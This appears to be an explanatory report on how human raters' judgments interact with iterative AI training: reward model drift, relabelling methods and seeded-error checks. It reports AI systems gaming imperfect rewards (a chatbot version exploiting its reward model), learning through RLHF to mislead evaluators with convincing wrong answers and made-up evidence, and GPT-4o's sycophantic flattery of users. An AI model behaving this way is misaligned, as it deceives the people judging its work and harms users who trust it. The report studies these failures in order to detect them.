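| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
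| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

When annotators judged the last reply in an existing conversation, each reward model predicted their choices well in the batches it had trained on, but only a little better than chance in later ones. Accuracy on later batches was even lower, between 50% and 55%, when annotators chatted with the character themselves. A developer still using the September reward model in December would have been training with a poor predictor of what annotators preferred by then.

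This probably does not reflect a reversal in the raters' taste. If their taste had reversed, training on the December choices should have made the reward model worse at predicting the September ones, unless it could tell from a conversation which month it came from. Instead, its accuracy on the September batch rose slightly, from 72.5% to 74.2%. Nie and colleagues attribute this consistency to their nearly constant annotation guidelines.

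A change in the material seems more likely, since each batch contained new conversations and replies. Prompts or characters that appeared in both a batch's training and test data could also have inflated the scores on familiar batches. Meta could have checked whether the annotators had changed by asking them to judge some of the September pairs again in December.

The reward models also overestimated progress. In side-by-side tests before the public launch, people preferred each new version to the previous one between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher between 53.6% and 57.6% of the time. A 52.5% win rate corresponds to an average gap of only 0.1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Individual pairs may have differed by much more in either direction, but a small shared bias could easily outweigh an average improvement of that size.

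Version 12 was over-optimised against such a reward. Its reward-model win rate reached 70.7% on user conversations, above the usual 50% to 65%, but fell to 43.7% on internal conversations. In a week-long randomised test, it hardly changed how many users engaged and reduced the depth of their engagement by 2.9%, whereas the previous version had increased depth by 18.2%. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had exploited unreliable parts of the reward model, and they then aimed for win rates of about 60%, with a limit of 65%.

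The damage in version 12 came from differences between the reward model's scores and people's judgments. Developers can find such differences by asking people again, as Meta did when it tested the new version on users. This doesn't work for mistakes that the raters themselves make, because the raters will approve of the result.

Style can also change for reasons other than raters' preferences. In the same project, emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12. To test whether this was because annotators liked emojis, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so it could not reward them. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model imitated emojis earlier in the conversation. Those conversations came from users chatting with previous versions, so a habit could pass from one version to the next without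 any rater approving of it.

### When the answers change and the raters do not

The records from Llama 2 and CharacterFlywheel cannot show how often raters accepted wrong answers. Wen and colleagues measured this directly by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning. Their study did not follow repeated rounds, and the evaluators' own verdicts were not used to train either version of the model.

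For question answering, the model chose one of two options for a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens and argued for it. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge an answer. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators did not know which model had produced an answer and never saw the same question twice.

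The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One was built to imitate people's judgements of arguments in this task, and the other was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only about 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between this reward and evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

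| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers accepted, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All verdicts that were wrong, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All verdicts that were wrong, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Change in overall acceptance | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

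The models barely became more accurate, so almost all the extra acceptances were mistakes. Assuming that accuracy did not change, evaluators accepted about 11, 8 and 14 more wrong answers per 100 answers in the three settings. On the same assumption, they accepted about 5 fewer right answers per 100 answers with the task-specific reward and about as many as before in the other two settings. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance.

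The evaluators made more errors without putting in less effort. They used the full three minutes for both question-answering models. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Most evaluators were affected, with error rates rising for 71%, 76% and 90% of them in the three settings. However, with only ten programmers, the programming result barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

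The trained model's wrong answers were more convincing. Before training, its answers sometimes began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other, or included made-up evidence unrelated to the question. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence, which included statistics, was more relevant. Its faulty programs were more tangled and hard to read, so evaluators relied on tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

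The same pool of people judged both models without knowing which was which, so the result must come from changes in the answers rather than a rise in trust. Over-acceptance could therefore grow from one round to the next even if every rater stayed as careful and suspicious as before.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of the imperfect rewards. These models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from what the training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

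### What the reward models could see

The strongest challenge to this experiment concerns its training, not its human evaluators. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the published code and found that the question-answering reward models were given only the question, the two options and the model's argument. Without the passage, they could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it against the text.

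The model being trained did not receive enough of the passage either. The code cut the text off after a few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. When the model can't find the right answer and the judge can't recognise it, training can teach the model little except how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

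They then corrected the set-up for the general reward model by giving both models the full passage, switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and letting the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept Llama 3.1 but shortened the passages again, accuracy remained close to chance, which suggests that access to the full passage made most of the difference.

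According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters often lack the time to check a long source. Wen also pointed to earlier research in which human judges could not read the full story. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, and that Wen's paper does not mention the restriction. Wen's team defended the shortened passages by saying that popular training software often cuts texts off, and that many companies may lack the computing power to train on long ones. But even Llama 2 could take in about 8.5 times as much text as the code allowed.

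The critique does not refute the finding that people who could read the whole passage accepted more wrong answers after training. It casts doubt on how often ordinary preference training would produce such answers. Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three models and did not repeat the human study, so we don't know how often people would have accepted the corrected model's remaining errors.

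This objection applies less to the programming result, because the code shortened about a third of the programming problems, compared with almost all of the passages. The code also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read. But no one has retrained that model without these limits.

For a judge without the passage, the perceived quality gap in the Bradley–Terry formula is zero, so style alone decides the preference. Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment is therefore best understood as the extreme case in which nobody who sets the reward can check the answer. The corrected experiment is closer to the opposite extreme. Over successive rounds, answers could become too difficult for raters to check, which would move a developer from the corrected experiment's situation towards the original's, even if the reward model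 can see every document.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later study, found a similar pattern in the wording of answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, which the paper gives as a 48% increase. On a test set called Marketplace, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked: empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and true statements chosen to give a false impression. The study again compares one model before and after training. It shows that approval and misleading wording can rise together, but it does not measure whether people became worse at spotting errors.

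### The GPT-4o rollback

A problem of this kind reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

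The update added a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. It said that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. But it did not publish a test isolating the new reward's effect, and the update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations.

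Nie and colleagues at Meta found a possible reason why such buttons reward flattery. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or wishing them good night. Users also tended to skip the button after a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so a model trained on the signal would learn to answer at length instead of asking. Meta therefore used predicted thumbs-ups only as an extra score when selecting training examples, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

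OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as its training. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had helped train the model, so a model that had learned to win approval would probably do well in it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

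OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI later called the decision to launch a mistake.

This sequence fits a fixed taste for flattery better than a gradual loss of vigilance, because the answers changed abruptly and users had little time to grow complacent about the new version. People may also enjoy a flattering answer but object to the pattern after seeing many, and a button under each answer would not record that objection.

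The case is weaker evidence about paid raters, because users were judging replies to their own questions, and often to their own opinions and plans, which gave them a personal reason to like agreement. Paid raters may find flattery easier to resist when it is addressed to a stranger. Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction. They accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in practice, but doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how much training on annotators' verdicts misleads people.

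## What happens when raters decide which AI answers replace human ones

A single mistake by a rater should do less damage in relabelling than in preference training, because it affects only one prompt's answer in the training data. Ye and colleagues designed their relabelling method, iterative label refinement (ILR), for tasks that raters find hard to judge. They tested it over several rounds with an AI model acting as the rater, and over two rounds with human raters.

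### One round of relabelling

ILR starts with a dataset of prompts and answers, some of them wrong. In each round, the developer takes six steps:

1. Split the dataset into two halves.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the pre-trained model on each half.
3. Have each model write proposals for the half it has not seen.
4. Ask raters to compare each proposal with the existing answer and say how confident they are.
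5. Replace existing answers with the proposals that raters preferred, up to a fixed share of the dataset, starting with the most confident verdicts.
6. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on the whole revised dataset.

The developer needs two models because a model tends to repeat its training answers. If the existing answer describes a random forest as a kind of woodland, a model trained on that answer may repeat the mistake. A model trained on the other half of the data has to rely on what it learned in pre-training.

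The cap on replacements was 15% of the dataset in the simulations and 10% in the human study. When Ye and colleagues tried different caps on mathematics problems, a 5% cap was too slow and large caps made the results less stable. In the simulations, the rater judged only pairs that clearly differed, such as two solutions with different final answers, so that swaps that change nothing didn't use up the cap.

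### Results against preference training

To study unreliable feedback, the researchers needed tasks with known answers and a rater who often got them wrong. A small language model did both parts of the human's work, with one version writing error-prone answers for the training data and another comparing answers. A larger model then learned from these answers and comparisons. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

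ILR did better than direct preference optimization (DPO) in all four combinations of task and model size. The table shows accuracy for one of these combinations, the larger model on the mathematics problems, and includes two modified forms of DPO.

| Training method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
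| DPO, proposals compared with existing answers | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| DPO, adjusted for random rater errors | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |

DPO did improve the model when the rater always chose the better answer, so the rater's unreliable choices were a large part of the problem. Ye and colleagues trace the failure to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A weak penalty let the model learn the rater's mistakes, while a strong one kept it from unlearning errors it had picked up from the original answers. ILR has no such penalty because each new model starts from the pre-trained one.

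The adjustment for random errors helped only a little, which fits the difference between scattered and shared mistakes in preference training. The small model repeatedly misjudged certain kinds of reasoning, and a correction designed for accidental clicks can't fix systematic errors.

The simulations tested only DPO, so they do not show how ILR compares with training that uses a separate reward model. The simulated rater also had the same tendencies in every round and could not become complacent, lose trust or grow tired. The results therefore show how a fixed level of rater error affects training, but not how people's errors change.

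### Replacing answers without a rater

The larger models were more accurate than the answers that had trained them, at least on new prompts. But when Ye and colleagues accepted proposals without asking a rater to compare them, replacing the same share of answers in each round, performance fell in all four settings and was worse than with even an unreliable rater.

They suggest that the cause may be model collapse, in which a model deteriorates after training repeatedly on its own unfiltered output. Or the proposals may not have been good enough. Each proposing model learned from only half the data, so it may have been less accurate than the model trained on all of it.

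Theory also gives reason to expect problems without raters. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) studies a different procedure from ILR, in which a strong model is given a weaker model's answers and writes new ones, and nobody chooses between old and new. Under the paper's assumptions, some error remains however much data the developer collects, because the strong model never fully identifies the behaviour the weak examples were meant to teach. The result does not establish the same limit for ILR, where raters add their own information.

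### What rater errors do to the dataset

A short calculation shows how a rater's two kinds of error affect the data. Let *h* be the probability that an existing answer is right and *p* the probability that a proposal is right, and assume for now that the two are independent. A swap improves the dataset only when the proposal is right and the existing answer is wrong, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *h*). It does damage only when the existing answer is right and the proposal is wrong, which happens with probability *h*(1 − *p*). If the rater accepts a share *a* of the better proposals and a share *b* of the worse ones, the accuracy of the dataset changes by

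Δ*h* = *a* × *p*(1 − *h*) − *b* × *h*(1 − *p*)

Replacing a right answer with another right one, or a wrong answer with another wrong one, leaves *h* unchanged. The table applies the formula to an early dataset, where 60% of existing answers and 70% of proposals are right, and to a later one, where the figures are 85% and 80%. The calculation leaves out the cap on replacements.

| Rater | Better proposals accepted (*a*) | Worse proposals accepted (*b*) | Change in early dataset | Change in later dataset |
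| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | +18.8 points | +6.2 points |
| Cautious | 50% | 5% | +13.1 points | +5.2 points |
| Lenient | 95% | 70% | +14.0 points | −0.5 points |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | +10.0 points | −5.0 points |

In the early dataset, the cautious rater misses half of the possible improvements and ends up slightly behind the lenient one. In the later dataset, more of the answers are already right, so a lenient rater fixes fewer errors and introduces more.

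Some of the lenient rater's trouble comes from being worse at telling good proposals from bad ones, with a *d′* of only 1.1 compared with about 1.7 for the balanced and cautious raters. In the early dataset, a lower threshold does little harm by itself. A lenient rater with the same discernment as the balanced one would accept 95% of the better proposals and about 48% of the worse ones, gaining 17.9 points in that dataset and about 3 in the later one.

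### Is being right more than half the time enough?

Ye and colleagues write that the dataset will improve as long as the rater picks the better answer more than half the time. This is true if the proposed answers are at least as accurate as the existing ones, but not otherwise.

Suppose the rater is right equally often on both kinds of pair, with probability *s*. The dataset improves if

*s* > *h*(1 − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *p*)]

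If *p* and *h* are equal, the rater needs to be right exactly 50% of the time. In the early dataset, the requirement is only about 39%. In the later dataset, it is about 59%, because the proposal is worse in 17 pairs for every 12 in which it is better. The lenient rater in the table picks the right answer in 57% of these pairs, so the dataset gets slightly worse.

The rater has to be right even more often if the same prompts are hard for both the human writer and the model, because the two then tend to be right or wrong together, and fewer pairs have only one right answer. If this removed 5 improvements and 5 deteriorations from every 100 pairs in the later dataset, 7 improvements and 12 deteriorations would remain, and the rater would have to be right 63% of the time.

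A developer who knows only that raters pick the better answer more often than chance can't tell whether another round will help. That also depends on whether the newest AI answers are still better than the ones they would replace, which gets harder to check with each successful round.

### Why caution pays off later

If the proposals stay 70% accurate and the raters keep the same habits, repeated rounds produce the following dataset accuracy:

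| Rater | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 4 | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 60.0% | 78.8% | 85.9% | 89.7% | 90.3% |
| Cautious | 60.0% | 73.1% | 81.4% | 90.1% | 95.9% |
| Lenient | 60.0% | 74.0% | 75.8% | 76.0% | 76.0% |

The cautious rater overtakes the balanced one in round four. Accuracy stops changing when the improvements that a rater lets in equal the damage:

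*h* / (1 − *h*) = (*a* / *b*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The final level depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is 10 for the cautious rater, 4 for the balanced one and about 1.4 for the lenient one. Accepting more of everything speeds up the early rounds but does not raise the final level.

A rater who judges single answers should become more lenient as the model improves, but in relabelling the existing answers improve too. If accepting a worse answer does as much harm as rejecting a better one, the rater should at first accept any proposal that gives an impression at least 0.64 times as likely to come from a better proposal as from a worse one. After one round, this cut-off rises to 1.59, even though the proposals are exactly as good as before. Some of the apparent growth in distrust during relabelling could therefore be the right response to a better dataset.

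The calculation assumes that each round brings new, independent proposals, but a real model may give the same wrong answer to the same prompt every time. One rater may reject that answer and a later rater may accept it. If a new rater sees it in each round and has a 5% chance of accepting it, it has a 40% chance of entering the dataset within ten rounds. If each rater has a 20% chance of accepting it, it has a 59% chance of entering within four rounds. After that, a model that always gives the same wrong answer will never propose a correct one to replace it.

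### When raters are sure of something false

Strictness helps less when the rater has a mistaken idea of what a good answer is. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied repeated rounds in which a model generates data, a verifier (a person or another model) accepts or rejects each item, and the model trains on the accepted items. In their mathematical analysis of linear regression, the trained model moves towards the verifier's beliefs. Accepting fewer items speeds this up but does not change where the model ends up.

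Suppose the best answers to a set of prompts are 100 words long, the model's answers start at 70, and raters think 110 is ideal. If each round of feedback halves the distance to the raters' ideal, the length goes from 70 to 90, 100, 105 and 107.5 words, and keeps approaching 110. The first two rounds improve the answers. Every later round makes them slightly worse, although the raters apply the same standard throughout and like each version better than the last.

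Experiments by Yi and colleagues followed the predicted course, although none used human raters. The researchers trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its images that a verifier rated most realistic. Its score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, the images stopped improving early or got worse. A small language model that wrote news summaries also improved over the early rounds and then levelled off, but its verifier could compare the summaries with reference versions, which raters of difficult answers cannot do.

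Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, reached a more encouraging result for raters whose mistakes are scattered. They considered AI-generated labels for a task with two possible answers, where a verifier accepts right labels at one rate and wrong labels at another. With unlimited data, the trained model becomes perfectly accurate as long as the accepted right labels outnumber the accepted wrong ones. If *φ* is the acceptance rate for right labels and *ψ* the rate for wrong ones, the labels can have an error rate of up to

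1 / (1 + *ψ*/*φ*)

before training fails. That is 80% for the balanced rater above and still 58% for the lenient one. Beyond that point, the model learns the opposite of the truth.

This helps to explain why a model can be more accurate than its training data, but the result holds only if the verifier misses all kinds of error equally often. A rater who catches most arithmetic slips but believes every confident account of boosting would do well on average and still teach the model a falsehood about boosting. Feng and colleagues also found that a stronger model is not always a better judge. Llama 3 was worse than the older Llama 2 at selecting among summaries Llama 2 had written.

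ILR differs from both set-ups because the existing answer stays in the dataset when raters reject a proposal. The human answers should therefore slow any drift towards the raters' mistaken beliefs, but this effect should weaken as raters replace more of them.

### The study with people

In their human study, Ye and colleagues gave online workers one to two minutes to write each original answer. They ran two rounds each of ILR and DPO on a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, and collected 1,000 comparisons per round for each method.

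The ILR model improved in both rounds. DPO with a strong penalty improved slowly, while DPO with a weak penalty improved quickly and then levelled off. The results most resembled the simulations in which the original answers were unreliable but the comparisons were accurate, so the researchers think people could still compare these answers fairly easily in a hurry. GPT-4o, not people, judged the final models, so some of ILR's advantage could come from style. Replacing rushed human answers with AI-written ones may have trained the model to write in a style that another AI rates more highly.

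Besides choosing fewer proposals in the second round, raters were more confident when they chose human answers than when they chose AI ones.

One of the screening questions may have favoured raters who prefer detailed answers. It asked for the area of a circle with radius 5 and offered two correct answers, one of which also showed the working. Workers passed only if they chose the longer one. This cannot explain a fall between rounds if the screening stayed the same, but it makes a dislike of detail less likely among these raters.

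### Why raters chose fewer AI answers in round two

Ye and colleagues suggest that the proposals had become too complex or were not reliably better. Complexity seems the weaker explanation because the second-round models started from the same pre-trained model as the first-round ones, and at most a tenth of their training answers had changed. They could have learned to write somewhat longer answers from the accepted proposals, but those answers are unlikely to have been much harder to judge. The instructions were also ordinary, and the researchers themselves thought people could compare the answers well.

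The second explanation is more plausible, but it doesn't require the model to have gotten worse, because the first round had already replaced the weakest human answers. The researchers made this effect stronger by counting only second-round pairs with at least one human-written answer. This excluded prompts where an AI answer had already won and the new proposal competed against it.

Suppose that raters chose 250 of the 1,000 AI proposals in round one, and that the researchers put the 100 surest choices into the dataset. If raters would have chosen an AI answer again for 70 of those 100 prompts, 180 of the 250 choices would remain among the other 900 prompts. The acceptance rate would fall from 25% to 20%, even with the same raters and equally good proposals. A fall of that size could therefore come entirely from making the easiest replacements first.

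Two other explanations fit the study badly. Raters read that a chatbot had written both answers, so algorithm aversion gave them no reason to prefer either. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, a 2025 comparison of human and AI-written test questions, 16 language researchers saw both kinds in random order and often preferred the AI-written ones, partly because they followed the guidelines more strictly. People can therefore prefer AI replacements to human work when they compare the two side by side.

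Bad experiences with the first-round model are also an unlikely cause, because the instructions asked workers not to take the survey more than once. Some may have ignored this or treated the second round as a new survey. But if most complied, most second-round raters had never seen the first-round proposals and could not have lost trust in them.

However, with as few as 20 raters per round, a small fall in acceptance could easily come from a change of raters alone. If individual acceptance rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average rates of two groups of 20 drawn from the same population will differ by more than 9 points about one time in 20.

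The rating scale also makes the fall hard to interpret. Raters were told to choose a point near the middle if the two answers were similar, and also to treat the scale as a measure of confidence. Fewer strong choices for the AI could mean that raters were less sure, or that they clearly saw the two answers were close in quality.

The most likely explanation is that the easiest improvements were made first, though chance may also have contributed. The study offers little evidence that raters became less trusting, and it cannot show whether they rejected more good answers, because the comparisons had no gold labels.

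### An experiment that could decide

A first check would need only the original verdicts. In the example above, the 900 prompts that kept their human answers had 150 AI wins in round one, or 16.7%. If the second-round rate for those prompts were lower, the early removal of weak answers could not explain the whole fall.

A better test would keep every original human answer, including the replaced ones, and collect a first-round and a second-round proposal for each prompt. New raters would compare the human answer with one of the proposals, chosen at random, without knowing which round it came from. Because each rater would judge proposals from both rounds, differences between raters would largely cancel out. Experts with enough time and access to sources would supply gold labels. To avoid being anchored by the model, they should record their own judgement before seeing any AI verdict, as annotators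 did in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling text in several languages.

| Cause of the original fall | Raters' choices in the experiment | Gold labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easiest replacements went first | Both rounds' proposals win equally often, but less often on the prompts that kept their human answers | Proposals equally good |
| Weaker proposals | Second-round proposals win less often | Second-round proposals worse |
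| Greater complexity | Second-round proposals win less often | Proposals equally good or better |
| Different raters | Both rounds' proposals win equally often, on all kinds of prompt | Proposals equally good |

To confirm that complexity was the cause, the researchers could rewrite the second-round proposals in plainer language without changing their content. Raters should then accept more of the good proposals. If they also accepted more of the bad ones by the same amount, the plainer writing would only have made all the proposals more appealing.

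Detecting a fall from 25% to 20% would take about 1,100 comparisons per round, even if every verdict were independent. Ye and colleagues had 1,000 per round, from raters who each gave 50, so a real fall of this size could have been hard to detect.

This experiment would explain the fall but would not show how trust develops. To show that, the researchers would have to run more rounds and randomly assign raters either to return for every round or to take part only once. If both groups judged the same answers in the last round, any difference between them would come from experience with earlier models, provided few returning raters dropped out.

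### Newer pipelines and fewer human choices

In much of the later work on relabelling, an AI system makes the choice. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), one language model both rewrites an answer and decides whether the new version is better. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a pipeline without human-written answers, in which a model revises each draft until an automatic grader passes it.

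An AI judge can check far more answers, but it can also share the model's blind spots. *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* warns that models are often biased and overconfident when they assess their own work, especially on unfamiliar subjects. The pipeline that revises drafts until they pass has a related weakness, as its developers acknowledge. They select training data that passes the grader, so the same grader cannot independently evaluate the finished model. If Yi and colleagues are right about the long run, such a model would move toward the grader's beliefs while still scoring well.

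Some systems use only the verdicts a rater is most confident about. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* reports that training on only a weak model's most confident preferences worked better than training on the full set of human ones. Ye and colleagues found a similar benefit in simulations, where one round of DPO gave 36% accuracy with the rater's most confident 15% of verdicts and 32% with all of them. These results support ILR's rule of making the most confident replacements first, at least for AI raters. People's confidence is often less reliable, and a rater can be most certain about an error that sounds right.

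Other methods allow more than a choice between the old and new answers. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), an AI labeller receives a candidate answer, with instructions not to trust it blindly, and writes a correct one if the candidate is wrong. This avoids a limitation of ILR, which keeps the better of two answers in the dataset even when both are bad. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for training with few reliable labels, rechecks labels during training because their reliability may change as the model changes.

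People are still important for correcting datasets that others treat as the truth. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) checked samples from two collections of logic problems and found errors in about 42% of the items. Correcting these errors raised the measured accuracy of leading language models by 11 to 23 percentage points. The study also used language models to direct human reviewers to the items most likely to be wrong, so there was less to check.

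Replacing labels with ones that people prefer does not always raise a model's accuracy. In *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025), GPT-4 and GPT-4o flagged some labels as unreasonable in datasets about the emotions expressed in short texts and proposed replacements, which people preferred to the originals. Replacing those labels hardly changed the accuracy of a model trained on them, which went from 0.652 to 0.653 on one dataset and from 0.689 to 0.692 on the other. When the researchers replaced only the training labels, accuracy fell to 0.642 and 0.680. If the test labels contain the same mistakes as the old training labels, a model that learned from better ones can score lower, and a developer who relied on the score would conclude that the raters had accepted too many of the AI's labels.

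## What keeps acceptance tied to quality from round to round

Developers can change how raters work, help them judge answers, or change what the model learns from their verdicts. To choose well, they need to know how often raters in the current round accept bad answers and how often they reject good ones.

### Known answers among the new ones

One way to find out is to mix answers of known quality in with the new ones. Some are seeded errors, which are known mistakes that raters should reject, and others are known to be good. The share of seeded errors that raters accept is an estimate of *F*, and the share of known good answers they accept is an estimate of *H*. Rearranging the earlier formula for the acceptance rate *A* then gives the share of new answers that deserve acceptance:

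*q* = (*A* − *F*) / (*H* − *F*)

For the round-one rater in the earlier example, the formula gives (0.56 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.6, the true share. When the rater became stricter, acceptance fell to 44%, *H* to 66% and *F* to 10%. The formula again gives about 0.6, so the answers were as good as before. A developer who reused the old values of *H* and *F* would have got 0.4 and wrongly concluded that the answers had become worse.

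This correction is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for AI judges. It matters most when the thing being counted is rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI judge decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. It recognised 87.1% of matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. At those rates, if the judge marks 5% of pairs as matching, the formula lowers that to about 2%, but it leaves a figure of 20% almost unchanged.

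Measuring *F* takes many seeded errors. If the true rate is 20%, a developer needs about 246 of them (1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05²) to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If one item in 20 is a seeded error, raters have to judge about 4,900 items to reach that number. Few developers could measure each rater this precisely in every round, so most would have to pool raters or rounds. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes adjusting the mix of right and wrong items to narrow the final margin of error, so that fewer checked items are needed.

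With 246 seeded errors, 246 known good answers and 1,000 new answers, the developer in the example would know *q* to within about 8 points. If the answers were harder to judge, so that *H* was 60% and *F* was 40%, the margin would be about 27 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the result becomes unstable when the two rates are close, because the formula divides by their difference. The correction is therefore least precise for the answers that raters find hardest to judge.

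The formula can also fail completely. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge flagged no defects in a batch of conversations with automated agents that handle transactions, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. For that batch, the formula gives a defect rate of zero or less.

### When seeded errors go out of date

Seeded errors copied from an early model can make raters look more reliable than they are. Suppose raters still accept only 20% of the old seeded errors but now accept 40% of the current model's subtler ones. If 60% of the new answers are good and raters accept 80% of those, overall acceptance is 64%. A developer who still uses the old *F* of 20% would estimate that 73% of the answers are good, and could mistake harder-to-spot errors for an improvement in quality.

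Old items are still useful for checking whether the raters have changed, provided no one sees the same item twice. Comparing raters' verdicts on a fixed set of them in each round with those on up-to-date seeded errors and good answers helps to separate the possible causes:

| Fixed set of old answers | Up-to-date known answers | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | *F* rises | The model's errors are harder to spot |
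| *H* and *F* both rise | Both rise | Raters have become more lenient |
| *H* and *F* both fall | Both fall | Raters have become stricter |
| *H* falls and *F* rises | *H* falls and *F* rises | Raters have become worse at judging |

The best way to find up-to-date errors is to have experts carefully check the latest model's answers. But experts can plant only the kinds of error they have found, so the measured *F* will probably still be too low.

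### Planted threats at airports

The longest record of seeded errors comes from airport security. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into X-rays of passengers' bags. When a screener flags a suspected threat, the system shows whether it was one of the inserted images.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added these images to the X-rays of 2.9% of bags. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more projected threats also caught more real ones. A screener whose detection rate for projected threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly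 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

But the projected threats were easier to catch than the items in the covert tests, of which screeners caught 79%. Some of the difference may come from projections that look artificial. Screeners' ratings in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), suggest that about a third of projections look unrealistic. The effect seems small, though. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, the same three researchers (2025) tested 83 screeners and found that threats were easier to spot if they lay at an odd angle to the other objects. They estimate that removing this clue would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. For AI answers, the equivalent clue might be a slight difference in style between a planted error and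 the rest of the text.

Screeners caught more of the projected threats as the years passed. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images, because the airport replaced as little as 10% of the images each year. As scores approached the maximum, they also became less useful for comparing screeners. A basic level of reliability required about 93 projections per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. The researchers advise replacing the easiest images when average detection approaches 90%.

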